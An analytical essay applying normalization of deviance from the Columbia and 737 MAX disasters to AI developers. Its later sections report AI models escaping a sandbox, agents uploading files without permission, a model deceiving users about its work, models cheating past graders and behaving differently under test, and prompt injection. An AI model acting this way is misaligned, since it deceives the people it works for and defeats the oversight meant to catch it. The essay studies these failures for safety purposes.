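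*Columbia*'s engineers had to estimate the damage without pictures. They used a model called Crater, which engineers had validated on projectiles of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. For the wing's front edge, they used a similar formula, which predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate it. Their one scenario for a strike there had an angle of 21 degrees. But the formula came from tests with ice, which is denser than foam, so they judged that the edge would hold.

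Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, was mostly concerned with what the strike meant for the next launch. She told a meeting on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight, and she suggested looking up the rationale for flying after the October strike. After reading it, she emailed Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". The board later described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew.

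### An echo of Challenger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the histories of the foam and the O-rings, and had a hard time understanding how NASA could have missed such a trend after *Challenger*. It concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", as quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. It also repeated Feynman's warning that O-ring erosion was "not something from which safety can be inferred".

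For Columbia, the answer to all four questions in the working test is yes. NASA had a written ban on debris, and its staff knew the tank was violating it. They didn't know why the foam came off, but they accepted the loss because orbiters kept landing safely. They compared new losses with old ones under the label "in-family", meaning within past experience.

Some details fit normalization of deviance less neatly. Engineers at first classed the January strike as "out-of-family", so they had not come to treat every strike as normal. Ham's email shows that a manager could see the flaws in the official reasoning when she reread it, although she had not questioned it at the review she attended. The board took the concept from Vaughan, so it did not discover the pattern independently, though it based its verdict on a separate set of documents.

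### The 737 MAX and its flight-control software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The 737 MAX, a new version, had larger engines that made it less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted when an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

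On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air jet in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the cutoff switches. The next day, the same jet took off as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the airplane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another sensor fault triggered MCAS, killing 157 people.

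Much of the public detail about how Boeing developed the airplane comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews, and they relied on the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators for their account of the crashes. The report is more accusatory than the *Columbia* board's, and the staff were arguing for changes to the law, which Congress passed later in 2020.

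Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model. According to a passage of the committee's report quoted by AirInsight, it had also agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the older 737. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

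Boeing's own staff did much of the certification work. Some of them, called authorized representatives, checked on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met its rules. In 2015, one of these representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. The committee documented four cases in the MAX program in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. In one case, four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator session. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA about the pilot's response time.

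The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with them. The FAA said in a statement that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as reported in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Like the foam slides, this is an argument from past success, but it is better supported because flying had become much safer over the previous two decades.

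### Where the MAX fits badly

Barkett and colleagues treat the MAX as a case of normalization, noting that Boeing expanded MCAS step by step and judged every change acceptable. That resembles the shuttle program, but NASA's engineers examined damaged parts from real flights, whereas for most of MCAS's development Boeing's engineers were making assumptions about a system that had not yet carried a passenger. Misjudging a danger that nobody has yet seen in service is a design error rather than normalization, because there is no recurring anomaly for people to get used to.

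The ten-second simulator result comes closer to normalization of deviance, because Boeing knew the result failed a written criterion. Its own hazard assessment said that a response slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. But Boeing did not come to accept the result through a series of harmless repetitions. It kept assuming that pilots would respond in time, and it did not tell the FAA about the result. The committee calls this a "culture of concealment", which points to a rival explanation, either withheld information or deliberate risk-taking.

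### The warning that did not work

The sensor alert is a better fit. The FAA had certified the MAX with an alert, AOA Disagree, to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that the alert did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing knew this, put off the repair and kept delivering airplanes without telling the FAA or pilots. One authorized representative also knew and did not inform the agency. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, later told Congress that Boeing had been required to deliver the airplanes with working alerts because they were part of the approved design.

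MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a disagreement between them was a sign of the fault that triggered it in both crashes. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, and pilots who had never heard of MCAS might not have connected the alert to it. The alert could have helped the mechanics more. After the flight of 28 October, the captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. If he had also been able to report that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, that would have pointed to the part a mechanic had just replaced.

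Two points of the working test are clear. There was a written standard, and people at Boeing knew the airplanes did not meet it.

It is less clear why Boeing accepted the defect. Unlike the O-ring damage, the missing alert involved no puzzling physical process, but Boeing still needed a good reason to believe the airplane was safe without it. Months of uneventful flights may have seemed like one, or the repair may have been a low priority. Continued deliveries are consistent with both explanations. In either case, an airplane without a required alert became a normal product, and once Boeing had delivered some, it presumably did not need a new justification to deliver the next.

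Boeing's secrecy does not fit the model. NASA staff recorded foam losses in papers that went to reviewers at several levels, and headquarters officials argued over the wording. The FAA could not normalize a defect it did not know about. Some people at Boeing probably got used to the missing alert while the company concealed it from outsiders, so the MAX is a mixed case.

### The months between the crashes

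After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines. Its staff also assessed the risk to the fleet using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, and estimated that more accidents would happen if nobody corrected the problem. The MAX kept flying until the Ethiopian crash, 132 days after Lion Air. The FAA grounded it three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discusses the risk analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

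A forecast of more accidents does not always justify grounding a fleet. Regulators often let airplanes fly while the manufacturer prepares a repair, because the risk over a short period may be small. As an invented example, suppose a fault would cause ten crashes in 40 years. If the risk were spread evenly, the chance of a crash in any five months would be about 10 percent. Someone would have to decide whether that is tolerable, and many people would say it is not.

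The accuracy of such a calculation also depends on its assumptions, which for MCAS would have to include how often a sensor fails and how reliably pilots respond. Boeing had not given the FAA the ten-second simulator result, which was evidence about pilots' responses. The Lion Air crew's safe landing on 28 October was weak evidence that pilots could be relied on, because that crew had been lucky to have a third pilot on board.

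The months between the two MAX crashes match normalization of deviance only partially at best, and may be better described as a calculated risk based on poor information. On the surface, they resemble the shuttle's review cycle more than anything else in the MAX record does, because officials received a signal, acknowledged it, analyzed it and allowed flights to continue. But a clean record could not have reassured them, because 189 people were already dead. They had also estimated the danger in writing, which is closer to knowingly accepting a risk than to losing sight of it. The cycle ran only once before the second crash, so officials had no later anomaly to judge by a looser standard.

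### A review of 33 studies

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) looked beyond the famous accidents, reviewing 33 studies that applied the concept of normalization of deviance to oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. For their qualitative systematic review, published in the *Journal of Safety Research*, they selected studies according to fixed criteria and compared what the studies described instead of pooling their numbers.

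Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence that all these industries show the four mechanisms they see in their own cases: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. This makes it harder to dismiss normalization as peculiar to NASA.

But the review cannot show how often organizations drift in this way, or how often drift leads to harm. It covers studies that apply Vaughan's concept, and a researcher who looked for normalization and did not find it would have had less reason to write one. The 33 studies are also spread over five industries, an average of fewer than seven per industry. Agreement among researchers who all started from the same concept is weaker evidence than agreement among people who arrived at it separately.

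### The cases that nobody investigates

The records on *Columbia* and the MAX, like the *Challenger* files, became public because of a disaster. Studying only cases that ended in a particular way, which researchers call "selection on outcome," can make a harmless practice look like a cause.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies tolerate recurring anomalies, and that 1 percent of each group has a disaster, so tolerance makes no difference to the risk. Investigators who examined the ten disasters would still find tolerated anomalies in nine of them, because 90 percent of all companies tolerate anomalies. To learn whether tolerance is dangerous, they would also have to examine the 990 companies that had no disaster.

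The Columbia Accident Investigation Board ran into a smaller version of this problem. Five of the seven known foam losses from the ramp had occurred on *Columbia*, and the board was at first inclined to fault NASA for missing such an obvious trend. But NASA had equipped *Columbia* with the right cameras earlier than most of the other orbiters, so it had pictures of the ramp from 26 of *Columbia*'s 28 missions and only 14 of *Discovery*'s 30. The board concluded that this difference in cameras probably explained the pattern. However, *Columbia* accounted for only about a third of the flights with pictures, so the cameras may not explain all of the difference in known foam losses.

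Hindsight also distorts the evidence by making the important warning easy to pick out. The board called the October 2002 foam strike a "strong signal". But when *Columbia*'s managers met on 21 January 2003, they discussed the orbiter's landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera before the foam.

Objections that people raised before the accident are the best protection against hindsight bias. The photo analysts asked NASA to log the October strike as an anomaly when it happened, and Boeing's representative asked about the single sensor three years before the first crash. But investigators picked these objections out of a huge number of documents because they knew which ones had turned out to matter. The same files may well contain equally urgent warnings about things that never went wrong.

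A better study would follow every anomaly that an organization accepted in a given year, whatever the outcome. Barkett and colleagues point out that intact organizations withhold the records such a study would need.

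## Experiments and calculations on near misses

Researchers can use experiments to study how people react to close calls that never became disasters, which disaster files can't show. They can present the same decision to different people and change only how it turned out. Statistical calculations can also show how much a run of safe outcomes should have reassured anyone.

### Rating a lucky manager

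For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager in a story. The manager, Chris, was short of time before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft, so Chris did not investigate a possible design flaw and skipped a peer review. Dillon and Tinsley described the story in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article with Peter Madsen.

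Some participants read that the mission had gone well. Others read that the flaw had caused trouble after launch, but the craft could keep sending data because the sun happened to be in the right position. The rest read that the sun had been in the wrong position and the mission had failed. Participants rated Chris about the same after the lucky mission as after the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those after the failed mission.

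Chris made the same decisions in every version. If anything, the lucky version should have earned a lower rating than the clean success, because it showed that the flaw was real.

This result resembles outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988) described medical decisions and gambles to people who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) repeated it with 692 participants and a preregistered plan, and again found that people rated decisions more favorably after good outcomes. This makes Dillon and Tinsley's finding more believable, although the 2023 study replicated a related effect, not the near-miss experiments themselves.

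### Driving through the storm

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had participants take risks themselves instead of rating someone else's decision. They operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. According to the 2011 article, participants learned that there was a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm and that such a storm had a 40 percent chance of destroying the wheels, so driving on carried a 38 percent chance of disaster.

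Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses, in which the rover had come through sandstorms unharmed. Three quarters of that group chose to drive the rover, compared with 13 percent of the others.

One could defend the drivers if the 40 percent figure was only an estimate, because earlier safe trips would then be evidence that it was too high. Suppose someone thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 40 percent or 10 percent, which averages 25 percent. After three safe trips, the lower figure is more than three times as likely as the higher one, so it is sensible to lower the average to about 17 percent.

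Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, which statisticians call Bayesian updating, and concluded that it did not account for their results. Participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If this also happens in organizations, the probability of failure in a risk assessment may stay the same year after year while the people who read it become more comfortable with the risk.

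### Near misses that alarm people

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using stories that include a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. It counts a good outcome as a near miss only if it depended on chance, which excludes last-minute heroic rescues.

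Dillon's *Close encounters* describes two ways people may interpret a near miss. They may see it as a disaster that they avoided and conclude that the system is resilient, or as a disaster that almost happened and conclude that the system is vulnerable. In the experiments, people given information that suggested the first interpretation were less likely to protect themselves against the next hazard, and information about the harm that had nearly occurred counteracted this effect. The wording of an incident report could therefore matter a good deal, since "the safeguards held" and "one more failure would have destroyed the vehicle" may both be true of the same event.

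Expertise gave little protection against the effect of near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. Both groups bought less flood insurance after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

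Evidence from real storms is weaker. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked at South Carolina after Hurricane Bertha missed the state in 1996. They expected that people who had evacuated for nothing might ignore Hurricane Fran later that year, but the false alarm had only a minor effect on people's decisions.

de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida while Dorian was approaching in 2019. Several months after the storm had missed, they questioned 255 of the same households again. Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4. Concern about the consequences, the perceived probability of a flood and the expected cost of damage did not change significantly. This agrees with Dillon and Tinsley's finding that feelings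 can change while estimates stay put. But people naturally worry more while a hurricane is heading toward them, and the researchers had no comparison group who had not been through a near miss.

Laboratory experiments suggest that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them, but most of these results come from one small group of researchers using invented scenarios. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for specialists in workplace health, calls the research "unequivocal" on this point, though the field results are too mixed to justify that word. The experiments are good evidence for one step in normalization of deviance, in which a harmless outcome makes a hazard feel smaller. They lasted only minutes or hours, however, which is too short to see a team's written standard change.

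### Airlines and unmanned spacecraft

Organizations might do better than individuals, since they can collect reports of near misses and assign people to study them. Commercial aviation is a demanding test because it already does this well. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) noted that the risk on US airlines had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers, and asked whether an industry with so few accidents could keep improving.

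*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (The Daily Universe, 2016) reports that airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the danger was obvious. Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but he thought they might be overlooking the ones that seemed benign. He advised them to look for events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts as normal because they happen so often.

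Near-miss reporting also depends on conditions inside the organization. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes Madsen's study of in-flight anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA missions. Staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency emphasized safety over its other goals. A drop in reported near misses may therefore mean either that the work has become safer or that people have stopped reporting them.

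### What 24 safe flights could show

Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. A conventional upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5 percent, and that value is about 12 percent. By that standard, the record could not rule out a loss rate as high as one flight in every eight or nine.

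In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the Challenger accident, Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. For a failure of the main engines alone, engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, while NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if management's figure for losing a shuttle were right, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

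He also reported that a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that the shuttle would be much more reliable because, unlike those rockets, it carried a crew. Their point that the shuttle got more care was reasonable, but it didn't show how much safer that care made the shuttle.

The flight record could hardly settle the disagreement. The probability of 24 safe flights is 0.79 at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and about 1.00 at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up 56 percent confident in the managers' figure. Reaching 95 percent confidence would have taken about 290 safe flights.

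One accident changes the odds far more. The loss of the twenty-fifth flight is 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. After that loss and the 24 successes before it, the same person would favor the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

But counting only losses discards most of what NASA knew. Half of the 24 flights had come back with measurable O-ring erosion, and they count the same as undamaged ones in that calculation. In tests, a ring failed only after losing about three times as much rubber as rings had lost in flight, so some officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected with the example of a bridge built to carry a certain load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the safety factor is not three. The design has failed, because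 the beam should not have cracked at all. In Dillon's terms, the officials mistook a sign of vulnerability for a sign of resilience.

### What the O-ring data showed

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what NASA could have learned from the damage. They used data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. Each flight had six primary O-rings in its field joints, and the statisticians related the number showing heat damage to the joint temperature at launch.

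They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with some other quantity. If *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted equation is:

log-odds of damage to a ring = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *t*

At 60 degrees, the equation gives each ring a 14 percent chance of damage. At 31 degrees, the assumed temperature at *Challenger*'s launch, the chance is 82 percent, or about five damaged rings out of six.

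Because a damaged ring does not by itself destroy a shuttle, the statisticians also estimated the chances that gas would get past the damaged ring, attack the secondary ring and burn through it. They estimated that the probability of catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31 degrees. Waiting for 60 degrees would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

These figures are uncertain. The coldest earlier launch was at 53 degrees, so the curve extended 22 degrees beyond the data, and the estimates for the later steps were based on very few events. The statisticians also knew how the flight had ended. But Thiokol's engineers thought temperature mattered even before the launch, though their charts omitted the undamaged flights that the statisticians included.

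A 2 percent risk also explains why past success was so persuasive. If all 24 earlier flights had carried that risk, the chance that none would end in disaster would still have been 62 percent.

### From shuttle flights to AI models

AI developers have a large statistical advantage over NASA because they can test a model on thousands of tasks before release. If no trial fails, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. With 10,000 trials, the limit is 0.03 percent, about 400 times lower than the limit from the shuttle's record.

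Even so, at a rate of 0.03 percent, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail 300 times. The calculation also assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the kind of work the model will do in use. If testers run 100 tasks 100 times each, and misbehavior depends mostly on the task, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000, and the limit is closer to 3 percent.

The larger difficulty is that developers keep replacing the model. Each new one is trained differently, so tests of its predecessor are only indirect evidence about it. The shuttle had a milder version of this problem, since flights before NASA raised the leak-check pressure were a poor guide to later ones. *Challenger*'s launch in effect tested a different joint, because it was much colder than any earlier launch.

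A hypothetical example shows how an old record loses its value when the model changes. Suppose a developer has seen 10,000 trials of one model without misbehavior and is about to test the next. There is a 5 percent chance that the new training has introduced a fault that makes the model misbehave seriously once in 100 tasks. The developer would learn nothing about that fault from another 10,000 trials of the old model. If the developer runs 300 trials of the new model and sees no misbehavior, the chance of the fault falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent.

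Earlier results are some evidence about a new model, because successive models usually share much of their training data and methods, and the same team tests them. Bad results may carry over better than good ones. If a training method led one model to cheat and the developer has not changed that method, there is good reason to expect the next one to cheat too. But a model with a clean record may have stayed in its sandbox only because it was not capable enough to find a way out, and a more capable successor might find one.

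NASA could not refly a mission to learn how close the crew had come to dying, but AI developers can often restart a model from the point just before a near miss and run it hundreds of times to see how often the episode ends badly. A developer that accepts a near miss because it caused no harm, without rerunning it, gives up information that may be easy to get.

It is unclear whether AI developers' staff respond to lucky escapes as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did. The near-miss experiments described here tested NASA staff, students, risk specialists and members of the public, but not people who evaluate or use AI models. Researchers could easily test this by giving evaluators the same record of a model breaking out of its sandbox and varying only the ending, so that the model reaches a live system, an unrelated network fault stops it, or the record ends without trouble. They could then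 ask the evaluators whether they would approve the model's release.

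## The argument for applying the model to AI developers

Nobody has yet run that experiment, so the case for applying normalization of deviance to AI developers rests mainly on analogy. Barkett and colleagues made this case in September 2026, in what they believe is the first sustained attempt. They worry about the companies developing AI, whereas most warnings concern what the systems may become able to do. They argue that a developer could complete all its safety processes and still drift toward disaster, because the drift happens inside those processes.

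### Three accidents and four mechanisms

The paper compares *Challenger* and the 737 MAX crashes with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Barkett and colleagues argue that in all three cases, warnings accumulated while people came to accept them. They attribute this to four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

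Three Mile Island is their example of structural secrecy. A relief valve stuck open, confusing and partly contradictory instrument readings misled the operators, and part of the reactor core melted. For years, operators had handled minor anomalies with informal workarounds, which nobody systematically reported or analyzed. This was a looser kind of normalization than the shuttle's, because no review produced an official ruling that could serve as a precedent for the next decision.

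The evidence that the same mechanisms operate at AI developers is uneven. As evidence of production pressure, Barkett and colleagues cite competition among a handful of companies and rivalry between the United States and China. They claim that people who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. But three of the four works they cite for this claim appeared between 2014 and 2018, and one of those is a theoretical model of a race. These three works may have predicted the pressure correctly, but they cannot show how today's developers make decisions.

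On false assurance, they argue that developers treat good scores on standard tests as evidence of safety and that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model. They cite OpenAI's report on the July 2026 escape, which is strong evidence of dangerous behavior but doesn't show why anyone had felt safe.

A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes closer to the mechanism. Days before that escape, he told CNBC that there had been "too much talk about all the negativity" and that most of it had "not quite come true", according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. He was talking about the industry's predictions, however, not a decision to release a model. In the same interview he described how government testers would find something in the new model, and OpenAI would either address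 it or reply that the behavior was good. Replies of the second kind could loosen a standard, but OpenAI could also have been right about the behavior.

Structural secrecy means that the seriousness of a warning gets lost on its way up an organization. On this point, Barkett and colleagues note that safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information, and that several safety researchers have resigned publicly, complaining that their companies put products first. That complaint fits structural secrecy poorly, because it suggests that executives heard the warnings and gave them less weight than the researchers wanted.

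Oversight is the best-supported mechanism in this argument. Developers write, run and enforce the evaluations that should constrain them, much as Boeing employees certified parts of their own airplane for the FAA. "Erosion" may be the wrong word, since AI developers never had an equivalent of the FAA. Without such a regulator, there is less to stop a company from drifting, but that does not show that it has drifted.

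According to the paper, mechanisms that appeared "singly" in the historical cases appear together at AI developers, which would make the danger greater. The history does not support that contrast, because schedule pressure, past success and structural secrecy all operated at NASA at the same time.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun", because the full evidence of normalization exists only after a failure. Resignations, revised policies and the gap between test scores and safety in use are all consistent with drift, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They add that Vaughan developed the concept for hardware that engineers could inspect, and that their paper treats companies and governments as more alike than they are. The paper gives good reasons to look for normalization at AI developers, but it does not show that normalization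 has occurred there.

### Trust in unreliable output

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had drawn a narrower analogy in December 2025, about companies that build products on language models and about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the model obeys them. Willison (2025) quotes his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, but vendors let their output trigger consequential actions anyway. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors relax or drop human checks, reasoning that "it worked last time". In Rehberger's view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

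A lack of past harm is even weaker evidence of safety for AI products than it was for the shuttle. Unlike the weather at a launch site, attackers choose when to strike, and they have more reason to once products handle money or private files. Rehberger's case for deviance is weaker, though, because the vendors he describes are departing from sound security practice and not necessarily from a standard of their own.

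Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had long worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm that made headlines.

### Where a model differs from an O-ring

A developer's response to a symptom in a trained model can remove the symptom and leave the cause. O-rings do not adapt to inspection in this way. NASA's leak check contributed to their erosion, but engineers could still measure the damage when the boosters came back.

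Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the grader catches 80 of those cases. The developer trains against the cases the grader caught. The next model cheats 40 times, and the grader catches 4. Recorded cheating has fallen by 95 percent and actual cheating by 60 percent, but undetected cheating has risen from 20 cases to 36. NASA's files at least showed that the erosion was continuing. This developer's records would show steady improvement, and its staff would have honest reasons for confidence.

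OpenAI has acknowledged that its fixed tests cover only known risks, and that models can recognize test patterns and adjust their answers to score higher, according to the RBC-Ukraine news report *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. It therefore also observes models in real use and uses AI agents to search for violations. However, OpenAI found that models with more "metagaming" (roughly, attention to how they will be judged) heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

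How well the engineering analogy fits also depends on whether models fail at random or in a consistent direction. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers gave models the same problems many times. Errors became more scattered as the problems got harder, and the researchers predicted that future AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, ordinary safety engineering should transfer fairly well, because backups and margins work best against scattered faults. Kinne objects that the researchers measured errors against the known answers to test questions, which leaves out open-ended work. Reward hacking is another reason to doubt the prediction, because training can reinforce it.

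It is less clear whether AI developers have a standard to deviate from. The industry has no mature standard, but developers do publish rules for their models and sometimes enforce them at a cost. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was more deceptive about what it had or hadn't done and tended to go ahead without asking the user's permission. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision in his newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

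This is the best single piece of evidence against simple drift. Even so, the newspaper interview he quotes describes the model as having regressed from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If that predecessor was the baseline, a model that deceived users slightly less often might have passed, however often Astra did so. No developer can promise a rate of zero, so someone has to choose a tolerable rate, even though a rule against deception sounds as absolute as the original O-ring standard. Unless the company writes that number down before testing, outsiders cannot tell whether the limit was chosen deliberately or has drifted.

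AI developers are also far more open than NASA was. NASA and its contractors mostly argued about the O-rings among themselves. OpenAI published six cases of misbehavior in September 2026, including some in which agents uploaded files to the internet without permission, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Reports Six New Cases Of AI Models Showing Misaligned Behavior* (2026). OpenAI added that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding capabilities at full speed indefinitely.

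Openness is a limited safeguard. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents and that most of the results were not public. People can also admit a danger in general while getting used to a particular sign of it, as NASA's staff did with O-ring erosion. Frequent reports may even help people get used to the incidents. After an earlier OpenAI disclosure, in July, Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that "we have become numb to all this".

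### Choice under competition

If developers say openly that the danger is serious, perhaps they still see it, expect their rivals to go ahead anyway, and continue on purpose. That would be a version of the deliberate risk-taking that Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find. The motive may be better than "amoral calculator" suggests, because a company can sincerely believe that the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead.

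The Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called their most advanced models dangerous, and that OpenAI representatives told reporters they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that the company would not take itself "far off the frontier".

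When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it left open the possibility of releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian news report. This was a deliberate decision, made in advance, that a rival's conduct could change what was acceptable, rather than a standard slipping unnoticed.

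An invented example shows why a developer might continue against its own judgment. Two developers each count a disaster as a loss of 100 points, falling behind as a loss of 10 and pulling ahead as a gain of 10. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if both race, 6 percent if only one does, and 2 percent if neither does. If its rival races, a developer loses 10 points on average by racing and 16 by pausing. If its rival pauses, it gains 4 by racing and loses 2 by pausing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and lose 10 points on average, though each would lose only 2 if both paused.

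A developer in that position already knows the danger. Better records would make its choice more visible but would not change it. The useful remedy would be an agreement or a law that also binds its rivals. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly told Mother Jones that protecting the public requires weakening the incentives that keep companies developing AI under commercial and geopolitical competition.

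But public statements are imperfect evidence of what executives believe. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight while preparing to sell shares to the public. An executive who sincerely fears some future system may still be relaxed about how often the current one lies. Competitive pressure also doesn't always lead a company to release a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though, in Mowshowitz's judgment, Anthropic had a clear edge at the time.

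Evidence of competition alone cannot distinguish this reading from normalization, because the two differ over whether the people who approved a model still saw its misbehavior as dangerous. Both could be true in one company if executives knowingly choose the pace and their staff get used to anomalies that it leaves no time to fix.

### Release, observe, repair

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment and describes it as a way of learning. In a March 2025 statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It cited its initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of caution out of proportion to a system's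 power.

Some flaws do appear only in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had evidently not anticipated. Others outside OpenAI defend releasing models promptly on different grounds. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, argues that holding models back looks bad once one counts the risk of extreme concentration of power.

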